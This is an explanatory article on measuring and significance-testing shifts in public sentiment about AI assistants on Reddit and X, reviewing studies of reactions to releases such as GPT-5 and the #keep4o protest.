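# Sentiment shifts in public discussion of AI assistants: how to measure them and test whether they are significant

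## What a shift in sentiment is and how it is measured

A sentiment shift is a change over time in how favourably people write about something. To measure sentiment about AI assistants (chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini), researchers, companies and journalists usually collect public posts from Reddit, X and similar sites. They label each post positive, neutral or negative, now mostly using language models, and compare one period with another. Ordinary statistical tests can check whether a difference is more than noise.

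For example, within days of OpenAI releasing its GPT-5 model on 7 August 2025, the press was claiming that Reddit had turned against ChatGPT. TechRadar's *ChatGPT users are not happy with GPT-5 launch* reported that thousands of Reddit users were calling the upgrade "horrible". Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, described "a groundswell of pushback from customers", and Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a furious Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes. That post certainly had an audience, but its upvotes don't measure how many people were complaining in July, or how many liked the new model and wrote nothing.

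Four conditions must hold for the claim to be true. The posts from before and after the release must come from the same forums, be found with the same search terms and be filtered for spam by the same rules. The sentiment labels must be correct, or have the same error rates in both periods. The change must be larger than the normal variation from week to week. Finally, the people who post must represent the people the claim is about, which is easy if the claim is about Reddit posters but hard if it is about everyone who uses ChatGPT.

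### Sentiment, stance, attitude and volume

*Sentiment* is the tone of a post: positive, neutral or negative. *Stance* is whether the author favours or disfavours a named target, such as Claude, regardless of tone. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) states that stance "reflects evaluative alignment rather than emotional tone". *Attitude* is what the author thinks of the target, whether or not they post it. *Volume* is the number of posts. Three invented posts show how these differ.

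| Invented post | Sentiment | Stance |
|---|---|---|
| "So tired of you clowns trashing Claude every week. It's the only one that reads my code properly." | negative | favours Claude |
| "Happy Friday! Gemini just invented my third fake court case today, what a champ, off to the library :)" | positive | against Gemini |
| "ChatGPT has been returning errors in Frankfurt since 09:40." | neutral | none visible |

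A program that scores tone alone counts the first post as bad news for Anthropic and the second as good news for Google. The third adds one to the volume but doesn't show how its author feels about ChatGPT. They were using it at 09:40, so they may well love it.

Tone and stance can also differ in real posts. *Stance Detection* (2023), a guide to classifying political beliefs, gives the example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which is cheerful in tone but hostile to Trump. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) introduced the first collection of tweets labelled for both tone and stance, covering five targets such as atheism and Hillary Clinton. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (Aldayel and Magdy, 2020) compared the two labels in 4,063 of those tweets. Of the tweets against their target, 54.8% were negative in tone and 32.9% were positive.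 Only about 35% of the tweets in favour were positive. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.12 between tone and stance.

Those figures probably overstate the problem for chatbots, because Mohammad and colleagues deliberately looked for tweets that expressed opinions about something other than the target, and people tend to write less directly about abortion than about a tool that has just failed them. Still, a post praising Claude as the only assistant that works also implies a negative opinion of ChatGPT, which can't be detected from the post's positive tone.

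Published studies do not use these terms consistently. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026), a study of Reddit posts around model releases, uses "sentiment" throughout but defines it as the post author's stance toward the model mentioned. Its neutral label also covers every post without an explicit verdict, including questions, tutorials, launch announcements and excitement about trying something new. Such posts are very different from lukewarm opinions. When Mohammad and colleagues gave annotators separate options for "neutral towards the target" and "no clue", the annotators chose the first for fewer than 1% of tweets.

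Attitude is harder to measure. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars et al., 2021) compared tweets by 1,129 Americans with the same people's survey answers on Donald Trump, masks, lockdowns and vaccines. Annotators of the tweets almost never identified the people who had given neutral answers. Excluding neutrals, around 30% of those whose tweets read as pro-vaccine or pro-mask had given the opposite answer in the survey. That figure is higher than an ordinary sample would give, because the researchers sampled the pro and anti camps about equally, and some people had changed their minds between survey and tweet. But two surveys of the same person agreed more often than a survey and a tweet did, whatever the gap in time, so changes of mind cannot explain all of the mismatch. The researchers suspect that people tweet only once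 they have made up their minds.

Finally, the number of posts on a topic and their share of the discussion can move in opposite directions. Uchiba and Miyazaki (2026), in *AI and Mathematical Work on Mastodon*, followed posts about AI by mathematics researchers and students on Mastodon, a decentralised social network. Between July and September 2026, the number of posts about what AI tools can do rose from 75 to 99, but their share of all the AI posts fell from 48.1% to 28.4% because other AI topics grew faster. The fall in share could be cited as evidence that mathematicians were losing interest in what AI can do, and the rise in posts as evidence that they were talking about it more.

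### From posts to a weekly series

Turning posts into a graph takes little machinery. The analyst fixes a set of posts (say, every post on the forum r/ChatGPT that names ChatGPT and no other assistant), gives each a label, and sorts them by calendar week. Then, for each week:

negative share = 100 × (negative posts that week) ÷ (all labelled posts that week)

A *sentiment share* is the percentage of posts in a period that carry a given label. Calculating it for negative, neutral and positive labels gives three lines to plot against the date.

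The lines don't show how many posts each point is based on. Nine negative posts out of 20 and 900 out of 2,000 both give 45%, but the first figure could easily have been 35% or 55% by chance. A careful graph therefore also shows the weekly counts. For the less-discussed companies, Rahimzadeh and colleagues leave out any week with fewer than 10 posts.

A calendar week can also mix posts from before and after a release. ChatGPT changed on Thursday, 7 August 2025, so a Monday-to-Sunday week covers three days of the old version and four of the new one. An analyst can instead use a *release window*, a fixed number of days on either side of the release date, and pool all the posts on each side. Rahimzadeh and colleagues used 46 days each way for OpenAI's models. This gives plenty of posts and separates those before the release from those after it, but it averages a bad first week with the five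 or six weeks that followed.

### What the neutral class changes

The positive, neutral and negative shares add up to 100%, so their changes add up to zero. With only positive and negative labels, a 10-point fall in the positive share means a 10-point rise in the negative share. With a neutral label as well, the positive share can fall without an equal rise in the negative share, because the neutral share can also change.

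Suppose posts in two forums start at 30% positive, 40% neutral and 30% negative. In the first forum, the positive share falls to 20% and the neutral share rises to 50%. In the second, the neutral share falls to 30% and the negative share rises to 40%. A company would want to respond differently to a loss of praise than to a rise in complaints, but a net score (positive minus negative) doesn't distinguish them because it falls from 0 to −10 in both forums. Around the release of GPT-5, Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that the positive share fell by 3.5 percentage points (pp) and the negative share rose by 10.3 pp. The neutral share must therefore have fallen by 6.8 pp, nearly twice as much as the positive share.

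The positive share can fall even when the number of satisfied people doesn't. If 20 of 100 posts are positive, 40 neutral and 40 negative, adding 40 more complaints lowers the positive share from 20% to 14%. This is a concern whenever the number of posts jumps, as it did on r/ChatGPT in the week of the GPT-5 release. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) counted about 700 posts a day that week, against a three-year average of 125.

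### Two weeks of 100 posts each

Suppose an analyst draws 100 random posts from a forum in the week before a release and another 100 from the week after. If 35 posts in the first sample are negative and 48 in the second, sentiment on the forum may have shifted, or the 13-point difference may be due to chance in which posts were drawn.

Statisticians start from the *null hypothesis*, the assumption that nothing changed: a post in either week had the same underlying chance of being negative. The best estimate of that chance comes from pooling the two weeks, 83 out of 200, or 41.5%. If the analyst could repeat the draw many times under that assumption, the gap between the two batches would scatter around zero. The *standard error* is the typical size of the scatter:

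√(0.415 × 0.585 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.070, or 7.0 pp

The observed gap of 13 points is therefore 1.87 standard errors from zero. The *p-value* is the probability of a gap at least that large, in either direction, if the null hypothesis is true. Here it is about 0.06. Most researchers call a result *statistically significant* when the p-value is below 0.05, so this one is just short of significant. The threshold is an error rate that the researcher accepts in advance. At 0.05, a test wrongly detects a change in one out of 20 cases where nothing has changed.

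The calculation that produces 0.06 assumes that nothing changed, so the result cannot be read as a 6% chance that nothing changed.

The *effect size* is the size of the change itself, here 13 pp. A newspaper could also write that negative posts rose by 37%, since 48 is 37% more than 35. Both figures are correct, which is a good reason to report the two shares. A *confidence interval* is a range around the observed change. The usual 95% interval is the observed change plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error here, calculated without the earlier assumption that the two weeks are alike, is 6.9 pp, so the interval runs from −0.5 to +26.5 pp. If many analysts drew their own samples and calculated intervals the same way, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true change.

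The interval is more informative than the p-value. It barely includes zero, and it also includes a jump of 25 percentage points, which would be a very large backlash. "Not significant" here means that 100 posts a week are too few to tell whether sentiment changed, so reporting "no change in sentiment" would be wrong. With 1,000 posts a week and the same two percentages, the interval narrows to between 8.7 and 17.3 percentage points, and the p-value drops far below 0.001.

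A significance test is still useful when an analyst has every post from both weeks, as is often the case because Reddit archives are available. Nobody drew a sample, and 48% is clearly more than 35%, but the test concerns the process behind the posts. It helps distinguish a forum that had become more prone to complaint from one that happened to have more complaints that week by chance. The formula also treats each post as an independent draw, which posts rarely are. The 137,154 posts in the r/ChatGPT study came from only 89,346 users, and arguments arrive in bursts as one angry thread sets off others. Both facts usually make the true standard error larger than the one the formula gives.

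### Size and cause

Significance depends on the number of posts as much as on the size of the change. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that a 33-point jump in the negative share around the release of V2, an early model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was not significant, because there were only six posts before the release and six after. A 2.5-point fall around the release of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was highly significant, with thousands of posts both before and after. A significance test can't determine whether a 2.5-point change matters in practice. It amounts to one post in 40, which is probably too small a change to lead a company to alter a product.

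One remedy is to decide beforehand on the smallest change that would matter, then test whether the actual change is at least that large. Dai and colleagues did this for long-run trends on r/ChatGPT. They tested whether a topic's frequency had changed by at least 10%, which is a stricter test than whether it had changed at all.

A shift in sentiment can be large and significant without its cause being clear. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, several things changed for users at once. The software developer Simon Willison noted that older models, including the much-loved GPT-4o, disappeared from a consumer account as soon as it received GPT-5. TechRadar reported that paying subscribers also got new limits on the slower "reasoning" models. The component that sends each question to a faster or slower version of GPT-5 also failed for part of a day. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets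 bumpy* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitting that this made the model seem "way dumber". Comparing sentiment in July and August would not separate the effects of these changes from each other or from disappointment with GPT-5 itself.

The timing of a shift can also suggest the wrong cause in less dramatic cases. The negative share also rose after Anthropic released Claude 4.1, but Rahimzadeh and colleagues read 20 posts per theme and attributed most of the shift to a performance bug in late August and to weekly usage limits that Anthropic had announced before the release. A sample that small is weak evidence for a cause, but it is stronger than the date alone.

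### Posts, posters and the public

The claim "Reddit turned against ChatGPT" doesn't specify who or what changed. On the most modest reading, it means that a larger percentage of posts about ChatGPT were negative in August than in July. Counting the posts and running a significance test can settle whether that is true, provided the posts from the two months are comparable and the sentiment labels are sound.

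A claim about *posters* is stronger. It means that people who wrote warmly or neutrally about ChatGPT in July wrote against it in August. The negative share can rise from 35% to 48% without anyone making that switch, if angry newcomers arrive or the same critics start posting twice as often. In the Mastodon study, for example, much of the growth in talk about AI's social and institutional side came from accounts that had posted nothing about AI and mathematics in July. To show that people changed their minds, an analyst has to follow the same accounts across both periods, because a weekly percentage doesn't record who posted.

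A claim about the *public*, or about ChatGPT's users at large, is mostly about people who never post. It is easy to generalize from posters to all users without noticing. TechRadar, for example, ran a headline beginning "ChatGPT users are not happy" based on thousands of people on Reddit, when ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. Dai and colleagues call the people who post on r/ChatGPT "only a highly-imperfect proxy" for the rest. They also point out that posts record what users feel is worth posting about. Someone who drafts emails with ChatGPT every morning and finds it fine has no reason to post about it, before or after a release.

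An analyst therefore checks a claim like the one about GPT-5 in a fixed order. The analyst frames the question, collects comparable posts, labels them, and corrects for labelling errors that change over time. Only then is the result worth testing, either as a difference between two periods or as a trend or break in a longer series. The analyst next separates changes in opinion from changes in who is posting. Generalizing from posters to the public comes last because errors in any earlier step affect it.

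## What studies have reported since ChatGPT's release

Early studies of Twitter, now X, found people mostly positive or neutral about ChatGPT. On Reddit, the share of posts criticising OpenAI's and Google's models then grew until the end of 2025, while the share criticising Anthropic's fell. None of the sentiment series continues into 2026.

### Twitter in 2022 and 2023

*Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues, 2023) used 3.07 million English tweets posted by 1.08 million users between January 2019 and March 2023. Each tweet named ChatGPT, an image generator such as Midjourney, or another generative AI tool, and more than half named ChatGPT. A classifier scored each tweet from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The researchers averaged the scores for each user before averaging across users, so every user counted equally, however often they tweeted.

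They also looked for job titles in users' profiles and compared each occupation's tweets about AI tools with a random sample of its other tweets, because some occupations are more negative than others on every subject. Most of the 30 occupations were more positive about AI tools than in their other tweets. Illustrators were the most negative by a wide margin, mainly because developers had trained image generators on artists' work without consent. Tweets about chatbots were less positive than those about image generators or coding tools.

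These results describe only the level of sentiment. To look for a change, Miyazaki and colleagues used a separate sample of tweets with the hashtags #AI or #ArtificialIntelligence. Sentiment in those tweets rose sharply in early 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. The rise does not show that ChatGPT made people fonder of AI, because when the researchers sorted the tweets by topic, only those about cryptocurrency had become sharply more positive. Crypto enthusiasts were adding #AI to their posts to benefit from the attention AI was getting. The researchers also followed individual users for 60 days before and after their first tweet about an AI tool. Afterwards, these users tweeted about AI more often, but on average no more favourably.

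*Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter* (Koonchanok, Pan and Jang, 2023) found that the negative share of tweets with the hashtag #ChatGPT fell from 21.75% in December 2022 to 13.94% in the first ten days of June 2023. The study analysed 314,645 tweets posted between 5 December and 10 June, of which 35% were positive, 46% neutral and 19% negative.

Most of that fall was matched by a rise in the neutral share, which grew by 5.6 pp, while the positive share grew by 2.2 pp. The topics also changed. Search engines and writing were among the leading subjects in December, while Google's rival chatbot Bard and marketing were near the top in June. Koonchanok and colleagues had removed obvious sales advertisements, but people offering marketing tips under #ChatGPT seldom complain about ChatGPT. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a change in what people used the hashtag for.

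Demirel, Kahraman Gökalp and Gündüz (2025), in *From Optimism to Concern*, analysed 1.1 million tweets with location data from almost the same months. The abstract describes mostly positive sentiment and hype alongside worries about privacy, cybersecurity and misuse. Although the title suggests that opinion soured, the abstract doesn't mention a change from one to the other, so it is poor evidence for a shift in either direction. Hedrih (2024), in *AI revolution or ethical dilemma?*, summarised an analysis of 4.2 million tweets from ChatGPT's first three months, which also found excitement mixed with concern about misuse.

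Other studies provide better evidence of an early turn towards criticism. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) studied 3.8 million tweets by 1.6 million users in 117 countries, from ChatGPT's launch to 1 February 2023. The conversation became more critical over those two months because the people taking part changed. Liu and Lyu, cited in the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), reported that early enthusiasm for ChatGPT in China gradually gave way to concern.

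Opinion also differed between communities on a single site. Researchers at the University of Rochester analysed 33,912 Reddit comments about AI from roughly the first six months after ChatGPT's launch, in 388 *subreddits* (Reddit's topic forums). Commenters in technology subreddits held stronger views, both positive and negative. Commenters elsewhere tended to describe AI as a force for good, though they also worried about jobs. A study's results would therefore depend on which kind of subreddit it mainly sampled.

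### Three years of Reddit posts

Rahimzadeh and colleagues made the fullest comparison between companies. They downloaded every post that started a thread in 20 subreddits between October 2022 and December 2025, but not the replies, where much of the arguing happens. After discarding deleted and removed posts, they had 668,063, of which 68% came from r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI. They then used a language model to search these for the names of AI models and companies, and found at least one in 363,546.

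To measure sentiment, the researchers kept only posts that contained text and named a single model, and used a language model to label each one positive, neutral or negative towards the model it named. The sentiment trends are therefore based on far fewer posts than the reported total of 668,063. The restriction makes it clear which model a post is judging, but it excludes posts such as "I've cancelled ChatGPT and moved to Claude", which are some of the most direct evidence on Reddit that users are switching.

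Over the whole period, 38% of the labelled posts were negative, 42% neutral and 20% positive. The companies moved in different directions:

| Company | Weeks in series | Change in positive share | Change in neutral share | Change in negative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 162 | −1.3 pp | −18.9 pp | +18.8 pp |
| Google | 141 | −1.0 pp | −11.3 pp | +14.6 pp |
| Anthropic | 100 | +12.2 pp | +1.3 pp | −14.0 pp |
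| Meta | 140 | +12.5 pp | −11.4 pp | −2.7 pp |

These figures come from trend lines fitted to the weekly shares with a method that gives little weight to brief spikes. Each line was fitted separately, so the changes in a row do not have to add up to zero. The series for xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and for DeepSeek cover only about a year and have no clear trend.

OpenAI's negative share rose from about 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. The neutral share, which includes questions, shrank, while the positive share hardly changed. This pattern is consistent with a forum shifting from questions about how to use ChatGPT toward complaints about it, rather than with admirers becoming critics.

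Anthropic's negative share, by contrast, fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27% in late 2025, and its positive share rose from about 20% to 35%. Positive posts outnumbered negative ones for the first time in the week of 20 October 2025 and stayed ahead until the end of the year.

The 22-point fall is larger than the 14 points in the table because it is measured between the two ends of the series. The early end is unreliable because only 88 posts, about 11 a week, qualified in the 55 days before Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024. There is good evidence of a fall, but 14 points is a safer estimate of its size.

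Most posts about Claude come from r/ClaudeAI, so the trend could simply reflect a friendly audience. To check this, Rahimzadeh and colleagues compared Claude's own subreddits with the rest. In Claude's subreddits, 36.7% of posts about Anthropic's models were negative, against 28.7% elsewhere, so those subreddits were not friendlier overall. But because the comparison pools all the years together, it doesn't rule out a gradual arrival of more satisfied users.

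Programming may explain some of the satisfied users. The most favourable shift around any release came with Claude 4, when the negative share fell by 10.5 percentage points. Anthropic had just made its coding tool, Claude Code, generally available. The researchers found mentions of Claude Code in 13 of 100 posts they read from themes that had declined after the release, and in 64 of 100 from themes that had grown. Choosing the posts by theme exaggerates that contrast, but the growing themes were clearly about coding and automation.

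OpenAI's rising negative share is harder to attribute to its releases. Across the eight releases from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1, the negative share fell by an average of 0.5 pp around the release date, which is indistinguishable from no change. GPT-5 was a large exception. Otherwise, much of the growth in criticism seems to have happened between releases, as it did in the roughly 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

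The share of negative posts can rise even when a product is surging in popularity. After DeepSeek released its R1 model, the number of qualifying posts about the company's models jumped from 119 to 2,253, and the negative share rose by 16 percentage points, the worst result for any well-documented release in the data. Many of the new posters were impressed by R1 but annoyed that it often failed to answer because demand had overwhelmed the service. Others objected to its censorship of political topics.

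### The GPT-5 backlash and #keep4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Users protested on Reddit and, under the hashtag #keep4o, on X. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues used a language model to sort the complaints on Reddit into themes. The share of posts complaining of declining performance was 9.3 percentage points higher in the 46 days after GPT-5's release than in the 46 days before. Disappointment that GPT-5 hadn't lived up to the hype rose by 8.8 points, frustration about removed features by 6.8 points, and complaints of inconsistent behaviour by 5.9 points. Some users said that GPT-5 had broken the way they wrote or coded, while others missed a companion. One wrote, "There's no soul in it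 anymore" (the researchers lightly reworded the quotation to protect the user's privacy).

The exact sizes of these changes are somewhat uncertain. The language model listed themes separately for 365 batches of about 1,000 posts, then checked each post only against its own batch's list. A theme could therefore become more common in the results partly because it happened to be on more lists.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined the protest on X more closely, using 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read all of them. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a friend or companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes, and 6% did both. Most posts, 59%, fitted none of the study's ten categories. One creative professional called GPT-4o "my partner in my creative business"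 and described its sudden loss as a huge blow. Non-English speakers also expressed grief. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes a Japanese user who had cried all morning over a model that felt "like a friend of my heart".

On X, attachment came up twice as often as practical dependence, whereas on Reddit the biggest increase was in complaints about performance. How the researchers found the posts probably explains much of this difference. #keep4o was a campaign slogan, so people who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to use it. The Reddit sample covered anyone in the chosen subreddits who wrote about an OpenAI model, whether or not they missed GPT-4o. The posts in Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts, about four posts each. They are good evidence of what upset the campaigners, but they can't be used to estimate how many ChatGPT users agreed.

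Lai also argues that taking away the choice of model turned private grievances into a collective protest about users' rights. To test this, she used lists of phrases to identify posts about losing a choice and posts about rights, then checked whether posts about one also tended to be about the other. The lists shared no phrases, but the rights category included language about choice and consent, so some association was to be expected whatever had set off the protest.

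Sentiment partly recovered when OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The negative share fell by 4.3 pp and the positive share rose by 3.1 pp. The share of posts about removed features fell by 9.2 pp, and the share about limitations and censorship fell by 10.6 pp. Rahimzadeh and colleagues describe this as de-escalation more than enthusiasm. Narrower complaints about technical faults and content moderation increased, and some GPT-4o loyalists dismissed the new model as an imitation.

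The 4.3-point fall after GPT-5.1 and the 10.3-point rise after GPT-5 have different baselines, so they don't show that OpenAI reversed about two-fifths of the earlier rise. The comparison period for GPT-5.1 began in the last days of September, just as another dispute was breaking out. According to Wu, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on 27 September that ChatGPT might switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. Part of the improvement after GPT-5.1 may be due to that dispute dying down.

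### Trust modestly ahead of distrust

*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025), another large Reddit study, gives a more positive impression. It examined 230,576 posts from 39 subreddits, written between 30 November 2022 and 30 June 2025. It defined *trust* as willingness to rely on an AI system with positive expectations of it, and *distrust* as active suspicion, which is more than a lack of trust. Five crowdworkers labelled each of 2,690 posts, and the researchers kept the 2,227 on which at least three agreed. After testing several models against these labels, the researchers used GPT-5.1 to label the full collection.

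Trust appeared in 31% of posts, distrust in 26%, both in 1% and neither in 41%. In most months, 30–35% of posts expressed trust and 20–30% expressed distrust. Trust rose in mid-2023, after the release of GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, and distrust spiked around OpenAI's developer conference that November. Neither change lasted. People mostly based their judgements on personal experience and on whether the tools worked, and seldom on whether the companies behaved ethically.

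The balance between trust and distrust varied with who was writing. Drexel University's *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?*, an August 2026 summary of the study's journal version, reports more trust than distrust in posts from business leaders, academics, software developers and technology professionals, and the reverse in posts from the general public, AI ethicists and journalists. A language model inferred these roles from the posts, so they are rougher than survey answers about occupation would be.

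Trust can lead distrust on Reddit (31% to 26%) even though negative posts outnumber positive ones (38% to 20%), because the labels measure different things. If a teacher writes, "I plan all my lessons with ChatGPT now," that shows reliance and would reasonably count as trust, but Rahimzadeh and colleagues would label it neutral because it gives no explicit verdict on ChatGPT. If a programmer writes, "Claude's weekly limit cut me off again," that counts as negative because it describes a frustrating experience, but the programmer may trust Claude's code completely. Definitions like these should make trust more common than positive sentiment and distrust less common than negative sentiment, which is consistent with the figures.

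The studies also selected posts differently. Pessianzadeh and colleagues kept any post containing a keyword related to generative AI, including posts about the technology in general or comparing several models. Rahimzadeh and colleagues kept only posts about one identifiable model. General discussion of AI can express hopes and predictions, while posts about a single product are often requests for help or complaints.

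The different end dates explain only part of the gap between the two studies. The trust series stops five weeks before GPT-5, so it misses the backlash, but OpenAI's negative share had been climbing well before then. At the average rate of the whole series, that share would have risen by about 15 points by June 2025, and distrust shows no comparable climb. The trust study also combines all companies, so a decline for one could partly cancel a gain for another. Neither team applied the other's labels to its own posts, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the definitions and how much from the choice of posts.

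### What is known about 2026

The #keep4o campaign is the best-documented case that continues into 2026. Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag, in several languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. That period includes 13 February 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT after about two weeks' notice. Besides asking for the model back, users discussed changes in its behaviour, whether its successors were adequate replacements, and how a company should withdraw a model. But Wu sorted posts by theme, reason and demand, not by sentiment.

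The Mastodon study of mathematicians runs to September 2026, but it tracks which AI topics they discussed, not how favourably they wrote about any assistant. *The AI Hangover* (Dexter-Milling, 2026) claims a long decline in the tone of online conversation about AI, based on three years of data. Dexter-Milling wrote it for Infegy, which sells the social-media monitoring software used in the analysis, and the claim concerns AI in general, so it is weak evidence about any particular chatbot.

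Khan and Celik (2026), in *Sentiment Analysis of Public Perceptions on ChatGPT and Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)*, analysed more than a million posts and found them mostly positive. Although the article appeared in January 2026, the posts end in December 2023, before most of the shifts on Reddit described here.

| Study | Posts analysed | Series ends | Direction reported |
|---|---|---|---|
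| Rauchfleisch and colleagues | 3.8 million tweets | February 2023 | more critical |
| Miyazaki and colleagues | 3.07 million tweets | March 2023 | mostly positive, no lasting trend |
| Demirel and colleagues | 1.1 million tweets | June 2023 | mostly positive, no shift reported |
| Koonchanok and colleagues | 314,645 tweets | June 2023 | less negative |
| Khan and Celik | over 1 million posts | December 2023 | mostly positive |
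| Pessianzadeh and colleagues | 230,576 Reddit posts | June 2025 | trust modestly ahead throughout |
| Lai | 1,482 posts on X | August 2025 | protest, no earlier period for comparison |
| Rahimzadeh and colleagues | 668,063 Reddit posts, a subset labelled | December 2025 | more negative for OpenAI and Google, less for Anthropic |
| Wu | 61,846 posts on X | March 2026 | sentiment not measured |

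## Framing the question and collecting comparable posts

The claim that Reddit turned against ChatGPT over GPT-5 is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which forums or what period to examine. An analyst free to choose both would probably find support for it somewhere. The remedy is to write down the question before collecting any posts, in enough detail that two people working separately would count the same things.

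| Part of the question | One possible choice |
|---|---|
| Target | ChatGPT, or whichever OpenAI model the post names |
| Platform and population | Reddit accounts that start threads in r/ChatGPT or r/OpenAI |
| Periods | 10 July to 6 August 2025, and 8 August to 4 September 2025 |
| Unit | one thread-starting post that contains text |
| Measure | percentage of posts whose author disfavours the target |
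| Smallest change that matters | a rise of 5 pp |

The claim is then that, in those two forums, the share of posts unfavourable to ChatGPT was at least 5 percentage points higher in the four weeks after GPT-5's release than in the four weeks before. Evidence can now contradict the claim. For example, if the share rose by 2 points, with a confidence interval from 1 to 3, the rise would be statistically significant but the claim would be false.

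Each 28-day period includes each day of the week four times, and 7 August is left out because that day's posts come from both before and after the launch. The 5-point threshold is based on Rahimzadeh and colleagues' measurements of eight OpenAI releases from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1. Apart from GPT-5, none of them changed the negative share by as much as 5 points in either direction.

The target of the sentiment is hard to define. Rahimzadeh and colleagues counted posts about any OpenAI model, so a post from August 2025 saying that GPT-4o had been a wonderful writing partner would probably count as favourable, however angry its writer was with OpenAI for removing it. The study may therefore understate the backlash. Counting only posts that name GPT-5 wouldn't help, because hardly anyone had used it in July. It would also discard most of the data, since fewer than 30% of the model mentions in the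 study identified a version.

The choice of periods can create a similar problem. For Anthropic, the researchers used the shortest gap between two releases, 55 days, as the length of the periods before and after each release. As a result, the same 2,695 posts served as the "after" period for Claude 4.1 and the "before" period for Claude 4.5. The share of negative posts rose by 6.4 pp after the first release and fell by 7.7 pp after the second. A performance bug and new usage limits during the shared period made Claude 4.1 look worse and Claude 4.5 look better.

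### Counting posts, people or upvotes

Suppose 100 people each post once about ChatGPT in July, and 30 of them are critical. In August they hold the same views, but ten of the critics post five times each while everyone else still posts once. Now 70 of the 140 posts are critical, so the critical share of posts has risen from 30% to 50%, although the critical share of users is still 30%.

The share of negative posts describes what a visitor to the forum would read, while the share of negative users describes what proportion of participants are unhappy. For a weekly series, counting by *user-week*, which counts each account once per week, is a useful compromise. It requires a rule for people who both praise and criticise ChatGPT in the same week, such as averaging the sentiment of their posts.

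Whether to include comments is a separate choice, and they far outnumber posts. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) collected 122,506 posts and 1,554,368 comments from creative forums, nearly 13 comments for every post. Comments include people who would never start a thread, but a keyword search misses those that don't name a product, such as "same here, cancelled mine yesterday".

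Weighting by upvotes changes the question again, to something like what readers approved of. With raw votes, one post with 10,000 upvotes outweighs 900 posts with 10 each. Taking the logarithm reduces the imbalance, giving the popular post four times the weight of a post with 10 upvotes instead of a thousand times. Dai and colleagues used a weight of this kind, based on net upvotes plus comments, but only to identify topics on r/ChatGPT. They counted every post once when calculating how common each topic was.

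Votes also can't be compared across sites. Reddit scores subtract downvotes, while like counts on X do not. *Measuring climate backlash in Twitter and Reddit archives* (Xu, 2026) found that tweets containing words about denial or hoaxes tended to get more likes. On Reddit, the link between wording and votes varied with the topic and the statistical model.

### What researchers can obtain

Most large Reddit studies use bulk archives. For years the standard archive was Pushshift, which copied posts soon after they appeared. According to Archive Team, a volunteer group that preserves websites, Reddit announced new restrictions on its API (the interface programs use to request data) on 18 April 2023 and banned Pushshift on 1 May. Pushshift's *NCRI Reddit Access* terms now cover subreddit moderators rather than researchers.

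A successor, Arctic Shift, releases new files every month. Smith and Hill combined these with Pushshift's files to cover Reddit up to April 2026, and report that the result contains the vast majority of posts (*Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit*, 2026). Some gaps are systematic. According to *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), Pushshift's data may lack posts that Reddit flagged as spam, posts deleted before Pushshift copied them, and quarantined subreddits. Arctic Shift's contents can also change after publication, because its creator, Heitmann, accepts requests to remove data (*Arctic Shift*).

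Researchers may be able to download an archive of Reddit posts without having Reddit's permission to use it. *A System for Dynamically Tracking Content Moderation on Reddit* (Baker and Kadiyala, 2026) argues that legal disputes and policy changes have practically disabled such archives for research. It offers software that records posts through the official API as people publish them.

Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy* requires explicit approval before anyone uses that API. Researchers may keep only the data their immediate project needs, and must rerun their queries on the latest export so that the results reflect deletions. *PETLP* (2025), a guide to using social media data lawfully, adds that researchers may not publish the data and must notify Reddit before publishing their results. The API is better for following an upcoming release than for studying a past one, because posts removed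 by moderators are difficult or impossible to recover, as Baker and Kadiyala note. An analyst collecting the August 2025 posts in December 2026 would therefore have gaps.

Reddit's own programme, Reddit for Researchers, provides older posts. Liu and colleagues used it to obtain posts from April 2022 onwards, but their data ended in February 2025, six months before GPT-5 was released. The programme is also small. OpenMined, Reddit's partner in the project, mentions dozens of researchers in its update *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing*.

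Price is the main obstacle to collecting posts from X. X charges $0.005 for each post retrieved, under a system that replaced flat plans of $200 and $5,000, as Duong reported in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (2026). X also limits pay-per-use customers to 3 million posts a month. Retrieving the 3.07 million tweets in the study by Miyazaki and colleagues would cost about $15,000 and slightly exceed the monthly limit. A search today would also miss any tweets users have since deleted.

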